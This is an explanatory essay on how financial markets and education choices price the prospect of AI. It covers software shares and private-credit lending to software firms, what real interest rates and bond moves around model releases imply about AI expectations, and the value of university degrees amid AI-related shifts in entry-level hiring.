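Investors have come to fear that AI will make software companies' products obsolete. *AI disruption in private credit* (Avalos, Cornelli and Eren, 2026) shows that at the end of 2021, software shares were more expensive relative to the companies' results than other technology shares. This premium shrank after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the end of 2025 it had become a discount. Software shares fell most steeply between October 2025 and February 2026. They lost almost 30% because investors worried that AI would disrupt the business of selling software by subscription, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Markets recalibrate amid shifting currents* (2026).

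AI can harm a software company in two ways. Customers may use an AI tool instead of the company's product, or AI may make rival products so cheap to build that the company has to charge less to keep its customers.

Private credit funds, which lend directly to companies in place of banks, had also lent heavily to subscription-software companies, whose steady income made them look like safe borrowers. These loans grew from almost $8 billion in 2015 to over $500 billion by the end of 2025, or 19% of all the funds' direct loans.

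### Why loans lose less than shares

Take a software company with no debt that will earn 100 next year. If profits grow by 5% a year and investors discount them at 9%, the company is worth 100 ÷ 0.04, or 2,500. Only 17% of that value comes from the first five years.

Suppose investors now see a 1.7% chance each year that AI will wipe out the company's profits for good. By the revaluation formula, the company's value falls by about 30%, to 1,750. A five-year loan to a similar company at 9% interest would lose a little under 4% of its value, if the lender would recover half the principal after a collapse. The loan loses less because the lender faces the risk for only five years and would get some money back if the company failed.

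Debt makes the shares even more sensitive. If a company's debt equals 40% of its total value, an 18% fall in that value cuts the value of its shares by 30%.

Shares can also fall by 30% without any increase in the risk of collapse. If investors expect profits to grow by 3.3% a year instead of 5%, the debt-free company is again worth about 1,750. A lender would still receive every payment until the loan came due. If the borrower then needed a new loan of 1,500 to repay the old one, a new lender might refuse to lend that much, because the loan would be 86% of the company's value, up from 60% when the company was worth 2,500. A loan's short term therefore protects the lender only if the borrower can repay or refinance it.

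### Have investors priced lenders' exposure to software?

Most private credit funds publish little about their loans, but American funds called business development companies (BDCs) report every loan each quarter. About a quarter of BDCs have shares that trade on a stock exchange. BDCs hold about $115 billion of loans to software companies, around a fifth of their lending.

Two findings that the BIS published in 2026 about business development companies (BDCs) seem to conflict. In March it reported that BDC shares had fallen by about 10% on average since October, and that BDCs with high software exposure had done about 5 percentage points worse than those with low exposure. In July, Avalos and colleagues found that investors valued BDCs with high and low software exposure similarly.

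The two studies measured different things. The March comparison tracked changes in the share prices of 37 BDCs between 1 October and 5 March, grouping the BDCs by their software exposure in late 2025. The July bulletin compared price-to-dividend ratios for two groups of 17 BDCs chosen by their exposure in 2020. A lender that had little software exposure in 2020 might have had a lot by 2025, which would narrow the difference between the groups. If dividends hold steady, a 5% relative fall in price lowers a ratio of 10 only to 9.5. That is easy to miss when ratios vary so much within each group that the two groups' ranges overlap.

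So the findings are compatible, but the March gap may still matter. Suppose the more exposed lenders have 30% of their assets in software loans, the others have 10%, and each has borrowed a dollar for every dollar of shareholders' money. Marking down software loans by 12.5%, about three times the loss in the loan example, would then create a 5-point gap. Either investors feared something worse than that example assumes, or the two groups differed in other ways. With only 37 lenders, a few unusual ones could account for much of the gap.

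In late 2025, lenders had not charged software companies extra for the risk, since these companies paid about the same interest margin as other borrowers. Margins had been falling for everyone, fastest on new loans. But Avalos and colleagues' loan data end in December 2025, before software shares had stopped falling, so they can't show whether lenders responded later.

Avalos and colleagues offer two explanations for the similar margins. The margins may be reasonable, either because the BDCs chose software borrowers as sound as their other customers or because the danger from AI is exaggerated. Or competition to lend may have made the BDCs careless. Less than 1% of software loans were behind on payments, a smaller share than in the rest of the BDCs' portfolios. That is mildly reassuring, but missed payments are a late sign of trouble, and they come even later when, as some borrowers can,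 a company adds the interest it owes to its debt instead of paying it in cash. About three-quarters of the software lending goes to companies that make products such as productivity and automation tools, which AI can replace most directly.

Losses could also reach many lenders at once. About 60% of BDCs' software lending goes to companies that borrow from at least seven BDCs, up from under 10% in 2015. A fund that lends to many software companies may therefore hold much the same loans as its competitors.

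### What a market price can tell the owner of an unlisted asset

Someone who owns a private software company, or an office let to one, may use listed software shares to estimate the danger, but a fall in their price can have several explanations. In the software example, a 1.7% yearly chance of ruin, growth 1.7 percentage points lower or a discount rate 1.7 points higher would each take 30% off the company's value. The explanation matters because an owner worried about sudden ruin needs to keep debt low, while one who expects slower growth may only need to cancel an expansion.

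Comparing several prices narrows the possibilities. If shares fall by 30% while traded short-term loans to the same companies barely move, investors probably don't expect many of the companies to collapse soon. If two similar companies differ mainly in their exposure to AI, the gap between their share prices excludes most of the effect of interest rate changes, which affect both. It also excludes any harm from AI that affects both equally, so it can understate the total risk. The companies compared also have to resemble the owner's. Most of the BDCs' borrowers are mid-sized private firms, so an index of large listed software companies may be a poor guide to them.

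A founder whose salary and savings both depend on the company is like the programmer who owned an office rented to a software company. In both cases, the asset is worth less to its owner than to the market. Selling part of the company at the market price could therefore make sense even if the founder thought the price was fair.

Appraisals of unlisted assets may not reflect the risk of obsolescence in time for owners to act. While software shares were falling, BDC shares traded at a growing discount to the stated value of the BDCs' assets, which depends mostly on the book value of rarely traded loans. Investors may have been too pessimistic, as they were about gas companies in 1878, or the stated values may have been out of date. In either case, an owner who needs to sell unlisted assets soon may have to accept less than their stated value, because buyers can see the listed prices too.

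Funds that offer to buy back their investors' shares may not let everyone leave at once. Business development companies (BDCs) whose shares don't trade on an exchange hold about a quarter of all BDCs' software loans, and they typically limit withdrawals to 5% of assets per quarter. If all investors tried to leave together, they could wait years for the last of their money, and would bear any further losses on the loans in the meantime.

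## What do long-term interest rates reveal about expectations of AI?

Share prices depend on both the profits investors expect and the rate at which they discount them. A government bond's payments are fixed in advance, so its price depends mostly on the discount rate. The most useful bonds here are inflation-linked ones, such as US Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices. The yield on such a bond is a real interest rate, meaning the yearly return, after inflation, to someone who buys the bond today and holds it until it matures. If investors expected AI to make people much richer, or to kill them, long-term real yields should respond.

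### The Ramsey rule

In Cochrane's pricing equation, a riskless promise of one dollar next year is worth what an extra dollar will mean to people then, relative to now. Suppose consumption is certain to grow by g. Marginal utility then falls by a factor of (1 + g)^(−η), where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal (earlier examples called it γ). People also mark the future down by a yearly rate δ, which covers impatience and the chance of not being alive. (In the discussion of waiting, δ was a building's payout rate.) So

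1 ÷ (1 + r) = (1 + g)^(−η) ÷ (1 + δ)

and for small values this is approximately

r = δ + ηg

which economists call the Ramsey rule. With δ at 1% and η at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. People who expect to be far richer next year would rather borrow than save, so the rate has to rise until enough of them are willing to lend.

Expected extinction has a similar effect. As in the earlier example, a 5% yearly chance of it would add about five percentage points to the interest rate.

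Since nobody knows the date, suppose instead that each year there is a 2% chance of growth jumping permanently from 2% to 30% (an illustrative figure). The yield on a thirty-year real bond would rise from 3.0% to 4.8%. If the 2% yearly chance were of extinction instead, the yield would rise to 5.1%. The two yields are close because an extra dollar would be worth almost nothing to people after a few years of 30% growth, and nothing at all if they were dead.

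These increases are modest because a bond's price depends mainly on the futures in which money is still scarce. In the example with growth, there is a 55% chance that the jump doesn't happen within thirty years, but those futures account for 91% of the bond's price. This limits how high the yield can go. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecasts imply about a 51% chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2056. If every lender believed that, and also that AGI would make money worthless the day it arrived, the thirty-year yield would rise by only about 2.3 percentage points. A 5% yield can therefore be compatible with a large chance of transformative AI, though not with near-certainty that it will come soon.

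### The argument from low rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in a January 2023 blog post. They defined transformative AI as technology that either raises world growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction, and argued that the prospect of either should make real yields high. The thirty-year real yield in the United States had averaged 0.7% over 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%, and in autumn 2021 Britain had sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. Because yields were low, they concluded that either such AI was unlikely within thirty to fifty years or bonds were badly mispriced. They were most confident that the bond market was not expecting transformative AI within ten years.

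The argument works only if real rates move with growth in practice as well as in theory. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) compared yields on inflation-linked bonds with later growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real yields tended to precede faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. The paper also used professional inflation forecasts for 89 countries to estimate real rates where inflation-linked bonds were scarce, and found a similar relationship. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version again finds that medium-term real rates are higher where expected or actual growth is higher. Earlier studies, many of which used short-term rates or cruder measures of expected inflation, had found a weak or even negative link.

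The twenty-year periods overlap and the four countries tend to boom and slump together, so the charts contain fewer independent observations than they appear to. Real rates in the data also never exceeded 5%, so applying the relationship to 30% growth means extrapolating far beyond that range.

The evidence on extinction is indirect. Chow and colleagues cite a study from Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Another study found that people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but neither measures an interest rate.

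Halperin still found the argument persuasive in 2026. The economist Sumner reports that Halperin takes the absence of extremely high rates as evidence that markets don't expect explosive growth in the next decade or two, though Halperin thinks a surge in growth like that of the late 1990s is plausible.

However, the level of rates is weaker evidence than it looks. With 2% growth and no AI, the illustrative Ramsey rule gives a rate of 3%, which is 1.4 points above the actual yield at the end of 2022. With an error that large, the rule can't be used to reliably detect an effect of one or two points.

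### Why the market might not respond

Chow and colleagues estimated that if yields were wrong, investors could easily make $1 trillion in the US Treasury market alone. But betting against a thirty-year bond is risky. If its yield rises from 2.5% to 3.5%, an investor who has borrowed the bond and sold it gains about 25%. If the yield falls to 1.5%, the investor loses about 34%. An investor who correctly predicts transformative AI in 2045 could still be ruined by 2030. The bet pays early if other investors change their minds, so the investor may not have to wait thirty years but must correctly predict what others will come to believe. If AI causes extinction before they change their minds, the investor gains nothing.

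A different objection is that the prospect of transformative AI could frighten people into saving. Suppose that AI has a 5% chance of arriving next year, and that consumption otherwise grows by 2%. If AI arrives, the consumption of people who own AI companies triples, while that of workers falls by 30%. With δ at 1% and η at 2, these are the real rates at which each group would be content neither to lend more nor to borrow more:

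| | Without AI | With a 5% chance of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| Workers | 5.1% | −0.5% |

If each group starts with half of all consumption, expected growth in total consumption has risen from 2% to about 6%. Yet workers would now accept a negative interest rate on safe savings. If owners can borrow freely, they will borrow from workers until the rates the two groups will accept meet somewhere in between. If they can't, workers end up holding the bonds and the market rate is close to −0.5%.

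Chow and colleagues anticipated the point about unequal gains. They replied first that asset prices roughly reflect an average of investors weighted by wealth, so the wish of the future rich to spend early should dominate. Second, they thought that growth above 30% a year would be impossible without benefits across the whole economy. The first reply is stronger, but it depends on the future rich being able and willing to borrow today. In the second, they seem to confuse total output with how it is distributed.

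New kinds of goods may also keep money desirable, as mentioned earlier. A comment on the post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* probably gives this possibility the right weight. Investors can't infer beliefs about AGI from rates alone, but most people who expected their own consumption to boom would still expect an extra dollar to matter less, so low rates are some evidence against such expectations.

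### One economist, two opposite answers

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built one model in which expecting transformative AI raises interest rates sharply and another in which it lowers them to zero.

In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) assumes that AI will raise productivity growth to 30% a year and take over all human work, and that the income from that work will go to households in proportion to the capital they own when AI arrives. Households therefore want to own as much capital as possible beforehand. Bonds don't count towards a household's share, so households will hold them only if they pay enough to make up for what the same money might have secured if invested in capital.

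Maresca calculated rates in the first year using two AI timelines, one based on Cotra's forecasts and one from Metaculus, a forecasting website:

| Timeline and bond | Growth expectations only | With competition for wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, one year | 3.1% | 9.9% |
| Cotra, thirty years | 7.2% | 12.2% |
| Metaculus, one year | 3.1% | 16.3% |
| Metaculus, thirty years | 5.7% | 12.5% |

The middle column shows the effect that Chow and colleagues describe. It barely changes one-year rates, because AI is unlikely to arrive within the year. Competition more than triples those rates. It also leaves everyone worse off, since all the households are alike and none gains a larger share by saving more. The households start out saving around 80% of their income, which Maresca concedes is extreme, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

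In Maresca's second model, growth rises from 2% to 11% but the risk-free rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if businesses adopt AI very fast.

The two models reach opposite results because they differ in who can buy the assets that will profit from AI. In the first, every household can, so bonds have to compete with those assets and interest rates rise. In the second, as The Breakdown's *AI could send interest rates higher* explains, workers have no access to risky capital markets. They save heavily because they fear for their wages, and since they can save only in safe assets, their money pushes the riskless rate down. Maresca thinks the two papers mark out the range of theoretical possibilities.

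Real households fall somewhere between these cases. Many own shares through a pension, but few can buy a stake in a private AI company. Maresca's models suggest that real rates might rise if AI companies sold more of their shares to the public, even if nobody's AI timeline changed.

### How yields move when a new model comes out

The level of rates has many possible explanations, so several researchers have looked instead at how yields change when news about AI arrives. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. On average, Treasury yields fell around a release and were still lower six weeks later, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The fall usually began two or three weeks before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

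They then divided the releases by whether Metaculus's median forecast date for the arrival of "general artificial intelligence" moved closer around the time of release (17 releases) or further away (13 releases). The falls in yields were concentrated in the first group. Yields did not change significantly in the second.

To check whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, keeping the number in each calendar year the same, and measured how yields had moved around those. In a second test they kept the release dates but slid the record of yields forwards and backwards by up to 199 trading days. The percentages below are the chances of seeing changes at least this extreme if releases had no effect, after allowing for the many bonds tested:

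| Releases and test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All releases, random dates | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| All releases, shifted yields | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| Good news, random dates | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Good news, shifted yields | 3.0% | 12.0% |

In a third test, bigger changes in the Metaculus date went with bigger changes in yields, but only in the shorter window. So the evidence is fairly strong for the weeks closest to a release but much weaker for the longer period. Leaving out certain groups of two or three releases also makes the good-news result statistically insignificant, though yields still fall.

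The study has changed since its first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), which appeared in July 2025, before seven of the 30 releases.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, repeated the exercise with three-day windows, which leave less room for unrelated news. They used 26 of the same releases, up to September 2025, and corrected the release date of one Google model by seven weeks. They also used statistical models to remove the part of yields that compensates investors for risk, leaving the short-term real rate that investors expect in the long run. This expected rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around the releases, depending on the statistical model. The result is only borderline significant and isn't independent of the earlier one, but it reduces the chance that the long windows produced the pattern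 by accident.

Anyone who bet that AI progress would raise real yields would have tended to lose money around these releases, even when they were right about the progress.

Taken literally, the Ramsey rule implies that good news about AI makes investors expect slower growth or think extinction or limitless abundance less likely. With η at 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have had to cut expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points, or about 1.5 points across all 30 releases, which is hard to believe. A lower chance of extinction or abundance cannot be the full explanation either, because it would not change the price ratio between ordinary and inflation-linked Treasury bonds of the same maturity, and that ratio moved at maturities of nine years or more.

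Maresca's second model offers one possible explanation, in which news of faster AI could make workers more anxious to save, lowering interest rates. In a 2026 model by Ricardo Caballero, which Andrews and Farboodi summarise, the gains from an AI boom go mainly to wealthy households, who save more of their income as they get richer. This also lowers interest rates, but doesn't require anyone to expect to become poorer. Kung, Lustig and Paron propose that AI growth would make US government debt safer, though the cost of insuring that debt moved little around the releases.

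Daniel Björkegren's 2026 comparison may help to choose between these explanations. Björkegren found that yields fell around the release of closed models, which only their owner can run, but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. If investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, this pattern roughly fits the explanations based on unequal gains. It could also be due to chance, since there were few open releases, or to other events in those weeks.

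### Why real rates rose anyway

Long-run real rates in the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, most of it between 2021 and 2023. AI is a doubtful explanation for the rise, because Christensen and Rudebusch find that yields fell in response to AI news. Part of the rise also came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Government borrowing is the other popular explanation. Between 2020 and 2025, official projections of federal debt ten years ahead rose by about 20% of GDP. Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in long-run real rates around 52 pieces of budget news, including election results and official cost estimates, and found that they accounted for only about a fifth of the rise. Rates fell slightly around Federal Reserve meetings, so those don't explain the rest. Christensen and Rudebusch suggest looking at causes that affect many countries,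 such as weaker foreign demand for Western assets, investors' fear of renewed inflation and spending on clean energy.

Three-day windows miss a good deal. Beliefs about AI may spread gradually, through company results and conversations at work, and AI investment may also affect the supply of credit gradually. Companies that borrow to build data centres compete with governments for the same savings, which can raise real yields even if no lender has a view on transformative AI. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, argued in February 2026 that AI would raise the long-run real rate by increasing both the demand for capital and households' willingness to spend. Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, expects AI to hold down costs and inflation enough to justify lower rates for some time.

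Klein (2026) wrote in August, in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, that real interest rates were lower than they would be if a lasting boom were coming. Klein based this judgment on the boom that began in the mid-1990s, when American productivity grew by 3.6% a year for about eight years, up from 1.7%.

Spending on AI suggests more optimism than interest rates do. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) infers expected growth from large technology companies' investment and industry forecasts. Andrews and Farboodi summarise the result as high but very uncertain expected growth. Because uncertainty encourages people to save, real rates could stay fairly low even if investors expected fast growth. Bond investors and the companies building data centres may therefore disagree less about AI than their behaviour suggests. However, in Andrews and Farboodi's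 simple model, changes in uncertainty explain very little of the fall in yields around AI releases.

### Which discount rate to use

The usual starting point for valuing a promise as safe as a government bond is the real yield on a government bond that matures when the promise comes due, which the US Treasury publishes every business day. Suppose the thirty-year yield is 2.5% (an illustrative figure), and the employer from the first example promises a pension payment of $20,000, in today's money, thirty years from now. The employer could cover that payment by investing about $9,530 today in a bond that pays exactly that amount. The bond's price is the same whether the employer expects AGI in 2030 or 2100, so the cost of the promise is too.

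If AI might change the payment itself, as with rent or a salary, the valuer should account for that in either the forecast of the payment or the arrival rate, but not both. If AI might change the yield, the valuer can try several yields. The same $20,000 is worth about $14,840 at a yield of 1%, compared with $4,630 at 5%. Maresca's two models would justify an even wider range, but only if most investors came to share the models' assumptions.

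What the yield can't supply is a date. As noted earlier, the market rate is roughly r₀ + λ(1 − m), where r₀ is the rate without any chance of an AI event and m is the relative value of an extra dollar after one. Very different beliefs can produce the same 2.5%:

| What lenders believe about AI | Rate without AI (r₀) | Effect of AI | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will change nothing | 2.5% | 0 | 2.5% |
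| 2% yearly chance that money becomes useless | 0.5% | +2 points | 2.5% |
| 2% yearly chance that they become poorer (m = 2) | 4.5% | −2 points | 2.5% |
| 1% yearly chance of each | 2.5% | 0 | 2.5% |

Lenders in the first and last rows would want the same yield, although those in the last row expect an upheaval within fifty years on average. If the yield fell to 2%, lenders might have become less worried about extinction, or more of them might have begun to worry about their jobs.

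## Is a long education still a good investment?

A degree is harder to get out of than a house or a bond. Its owner can't sell it, a lender can't repossess it, and it pays only through the graduate's own work over about forty years. Because degrees aren't traded, they have no market price, and a student has to estimate what one is worth.

### What a degree is worth

Suppose a degree costs $150,000, including the wages the student gives up, and raises earnings by $20,000 a year for 40 years (all the examples here are illustrative). For simplicity, assume the whole cost falls at graduation and the first year's extra earnings arrive a year later. At a real interest rate of 4%, the extra earnings are worth about $396,000 at graduation.

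Now add a yearly chance λ that the premium vanishes for good. The payment due t years after graduation is then worth

20,000 × ((1 − λ) ÷ 1.04)ᵗ

because the premium has to survive t years and the student discounts it t times. Adding up forty such payments gives these values:

| Yearly chance that the premium vanishes | Value of the premium | Gain or loss after the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $396,000 | +$246,000 |
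| 2% | $296,000 | +$146,000 |
| 5% | $205,000 | +$55,000 |
| 8% | $152,000 | +$2,000 |
| 10% | $128,000 | −$22,000 |

The degree breaks even if λ is about 8% a year. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel implied a rate of roughly 2% a year for AGI, but λ could be lower or higher than that, because graduates might keep an advantage after AGI or lose it to much weaker systems. Uncertainty about λ also raises the expected value of the premium, as it did for the office building. If λ is equally likely to be zero or 10%, the premium is worth $262,000 on average, compared with $205,000 if λ is known to be 5%.

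The premium is the gap between what someone earns with the degree and what they would earn without it. Suppose a graduate earns $70,000 and would otherwise earn $50,000. If AI lowers both figures by $15,000 a year, the degree is worth as much as before. If it lowers both by 30%, the premium falls to $14,000 a year, which is still worth $277,000. But if AI doesn't change graduates' pay and raises electricians' pay to $70,000, a graduate who could have been an electrician has wasted the $150,000 the degree cost.

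In the United States, median earnings are about 80% higher for people with at least a bachelor's degree than for high-school graduates, according to Census estimates cited by the FII Institute (2026). The premium has barely grown since the early 2000s. Some of these graduates would have earned more even without a degree, so the true return is smaller. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the last three years among young people with and without degrees, so bad news about graduates' jobs doesn't necessarily mean the gap is closing.

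### Skills that already wear out

Some degrees lost value quickly long before ChatGPT. In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, Deming and Noray (2020) used online job advertisements to measure how the skills employers wanted changed between 2007 and 2019. They found that the earnings premium for subjects such as computer science, engineering and business declined rapidly. In their model, workers learn on the job while their older skills become obsolete, so pay rises less with experience in fast-changing careers. An earlier version, *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, estimated that the return to applied technical degrees fell by more than 50% in the first decade of work. Many of these graduates also left technical occupations.

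If a technical degree initially pays $10,000 a year more than another degree, and that advantage halves every ten years, the advantage is worth about $92,000 over a career, compared with $198,000 if it stayed at $10,000 a year. A student who compares starting salaries will therefore overvalue the technical degree, even without any AI shock.

Universities can make a similar mistake. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) models a planner who divides students' time between two skills and assumes their current prices are fixed. In the model, AI makes teaching one skill more productive, so the planner teaches more of it as AI improves, ignoring the possibility that AI is also making that skill cheap to buy.

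### Are young graduates already losing out?

The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

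Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. It was flat or rising where they use it mainly to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap, which shrank in one of their own checks. The difference in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 18 percentage points. After they allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, it was 9 points and no longer significant at the usual 5% level. Perhaps graduates had a bad few years for other reasons, or perhaps AI does the kind of work that graduates do. The first explanation would be better news for someone starting a degree, because ordinary slumps are temporary.

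Timing is the main argument against AI as the cause. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used unemployment insurance records to show that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. The Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder* found that vacancies in the most exposed jobs peaked in March and April 2022. It also noted that the number of workers aged 22 to 25 depends almost entirely on new hiring, so any hiring freeze will affect that group first.

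Interest rates also rose in 2022, so they are an obvious possible cause of the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen argued in a February reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), that rates are a poor explanation. The gap between entry-level and other hiring has kept widening since rates peaked, which supports their argument but doesn't establish what started the gap.

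The effects of AI are easier to separate from those of interest rates in Sweden, because its central bank raised rates seven months before ChatGPT appeared. In *Same Storm, Different Boats*, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026) studied 4.6 million job advertisements and found that the extra decline in occupations exposed to AI mostly followed the rate rise. But national employment registers showed that, within the same employers, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 5.5% by early 2025, relative to less exposed ones, while employment of workers over 50 had risen by 1.3%. Most of the young workers' decline came in 2024 and 2025, which fits the spread of AI better than the rate rise. However, employment in these groups was already following somewhat different trends before 2022, and Lodefalk and colleagues note that a Finnish study with the same design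 found no effect.

Another study found that the firms that invested most in AI increased their entry-level headcount by 12% in the two years after adopting it. The study, by the finance company Ramp and the workforce research company Revelio Labs, covered more than 21,000 American firms and is reported in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). This need not contradict the payroll data, because growing firms can afford both AI and new staff, and the comparison doesn't count jobs lost at competitors.

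Exposure can also help a graduate. Frank and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles with three million course syllabi and found that graduates whose courses covered more AI-exposed tasks had higher first salaries and shorter job searches after ChatGPT was released. The association with salary is tiny and statistically weak, and the salaries are estimates from a model. Still, the results don't fit well with the idea that learning to write or code had already become useless. A preliminary analysis reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that young computer science graduates' prospects had worsened but were still better than those of graduates in most other majors.

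AI probably explains some of the recent fall in entry-level hiring, but the studies can't show how much. Graduates also lose less from a slow start than they would if the premium disappeared. In the example, missing the first two years of the premium costs about $38,000, a tenth of its value. The loss would be larger if those years were the only chance to gain experience that AI can't replace.

### Buying an education in stages

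Education comes in stages, so a student can respond to news about AI before paying for all of it. *An Empirical Investigation of the Option Value of College Enrollment* (Stange, 2012) measured the value of being able to decide whether to stay in college after learning about one's own ability and tastes. For the average American high-school graduate, this option accounted for 14% of the value of the opportunity to attend college. It was worth most to students of moderate aptitude, who presumably have the most doubt about whether to finish.

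News about AI can make the option to leave early worth more. Suppose the student pays $75,000 now and $75,000 in two years, graduates after four, and has a 60% chance of learning after two years that the premium will never appear. On average, a student who had to finish would lose about $9,000, while one who could leave would gain about $33,000, even if employers placed no value on half a degree.

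A student who can transfer credits may be able to switch fields instead of dropping out, which is a reason to take general courses first and specialise later. Specialised degrees tie graduates more closely to one occupation. More than 75% of young Americans with a bachelor's degree in nursing work as nurses, according to NOTUS's *Which College Majors Have the Best (and Worst) Career Paths?*. They often start on higher pay than their peers, who may overtake them later.

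A general education may be a poor hedge against AI. *How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?* (Light, 2026) compared course descriptions from 1,019 American colleges with the tasks that AI can do. The most exposed fields were those that rely heavily on writing and data analysis. These skills also make a general degree useful in many jobs. A student with such a degree can move to another office job if the first turns out to be the wrong choice, but this does not protect them if office work as a whole loses value.

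Shorter courses put less money at risk each time, and people can take another when the first goes out of date. That only works if colleges let them return. Yang (2025) modelled a situation in which people could no longer delay college, pause their studies or come back later, and found that the total value of college to them would fall by a quarter. Access at later ages mattered more to people who started out less advantaged.

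Students can also work while they study. If part-time work or an apprenticeship reduced the cost in the first example from $150,000 to $110,000, the degree would break even at a 12% yearly chance of losing the premium, rather than 8%.

### Medicine or a short technical course?

Suppose the 22-year-old medical student's training costs $350,000 in present value, after counting pay during hospital training, and raises earnings by $100,000 a year from age 30 until 65. A one-year technical course costs $30,000 and raises earnings by $10,000 a year from the second year until 65. If AI wiped out both premiums on the same date, these would be the net gains in today's money:

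| AI ends both premiums after | Medicine | Technical course |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | −$350,000 | +$5,000 |
| 10 years | −$212,000 | +$41,000 |
| 15 years | +$89,000 | +$72,000 |
| 30 years | +$706,000 | +$133,000 |
| Never | +$1,014,000 | +$164,000 |

Medicine does better only if its premium lasts at least about fifteen years from the start of training. If there is a constant yearly chance of losing both premiums, the two choices are about equal when that chance is 6%, and medicine is better when it is lower.

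This comparison depends heavily on the assumption that both premiums end at the same time. A technical skill might lose its value within three years, while the law might still require a doctor to examine patients, operate and take responsibility for mistakes. Someone could expect AI to outperform doctors at diagnosis by 2030 and still reasonably choose medicine, if they expect licensing rules and hands-on work to protect doctors' incomes for another decade. An advantage of the technical course is that a student can start again without losing much time or money.

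### What students did in 2026

American students moved away from computing in 2026. Enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% in graduate programmes, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%, and enrolment in health courses at four-year colleges rose by 6.2%. *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026), also from the National Student Clearinghouse, shows that computing enrolment at four-year colleges had already fallen by 8.1% in autumn 2025, to about 606,000 students.

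Fear of AI fits this pattern, but it isn't the only possible cause. Michigan Public (2026) reported that when computing enrolment fell in 2025, there were also fewer international students, after the federal government disrupted the visa process. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) lists affordability and new limits on federal graduate loans alongside AI. Visas and graduate loans could explain much of the fall in master's programmes, but they can hardly explain a fall of 12% at two-year colleges. A weak market for junior programmers could explain the fall at two-year colleges, whether or not AI caused that weakness.

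Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors* reports that 47% of the 3,801 students in a Gallup and Lumina Foundation survey had thought about changing their major because of AI, and Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reports that 16% had done so. But the pollsters didn't ask whether those students had moved towards or away from subjects exposed to AI. Some may have moved towards them to prepare for working with AI, as the Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* points out.

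That would help explain why the overall shift was still small in 2025. Light found that a field one standard deviation more exposed to AI lost about 1.5% of its enrolment, relative to other fields, between 2022–23 and 2025–26. Computing's share of enrolment fell in 2025–26 for the first time in about twenty years, but by much less than after the dot-com crash. In the Economic Innovation Group's data, enrolment in the most exposed group of degrees was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017, because growth in subjects such as engineering outweighed the decline in computing. Lichtenberg (2026) reported a Goldman Sachs analysis that found students leaving the majors most exposed to AI. Both findings can be true because the comparison with 2017 includes five years of growth before ChatGPT.

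Enrolment reflects what students believe a degree will be worth, and they may be wrong. After the dot-com crash, students turned away from computing shortly before a long boom in the subject. If many leave now, those who stay will face less competition when they graduate, but that will help little if employers no longer want junior programmers. The study planned in *Adapting to AI* (Chuan, 2026) may be a better test of AI's influence. It would give some undergraduates information about AI's effects on occupations and compare their later choices with those of other students.

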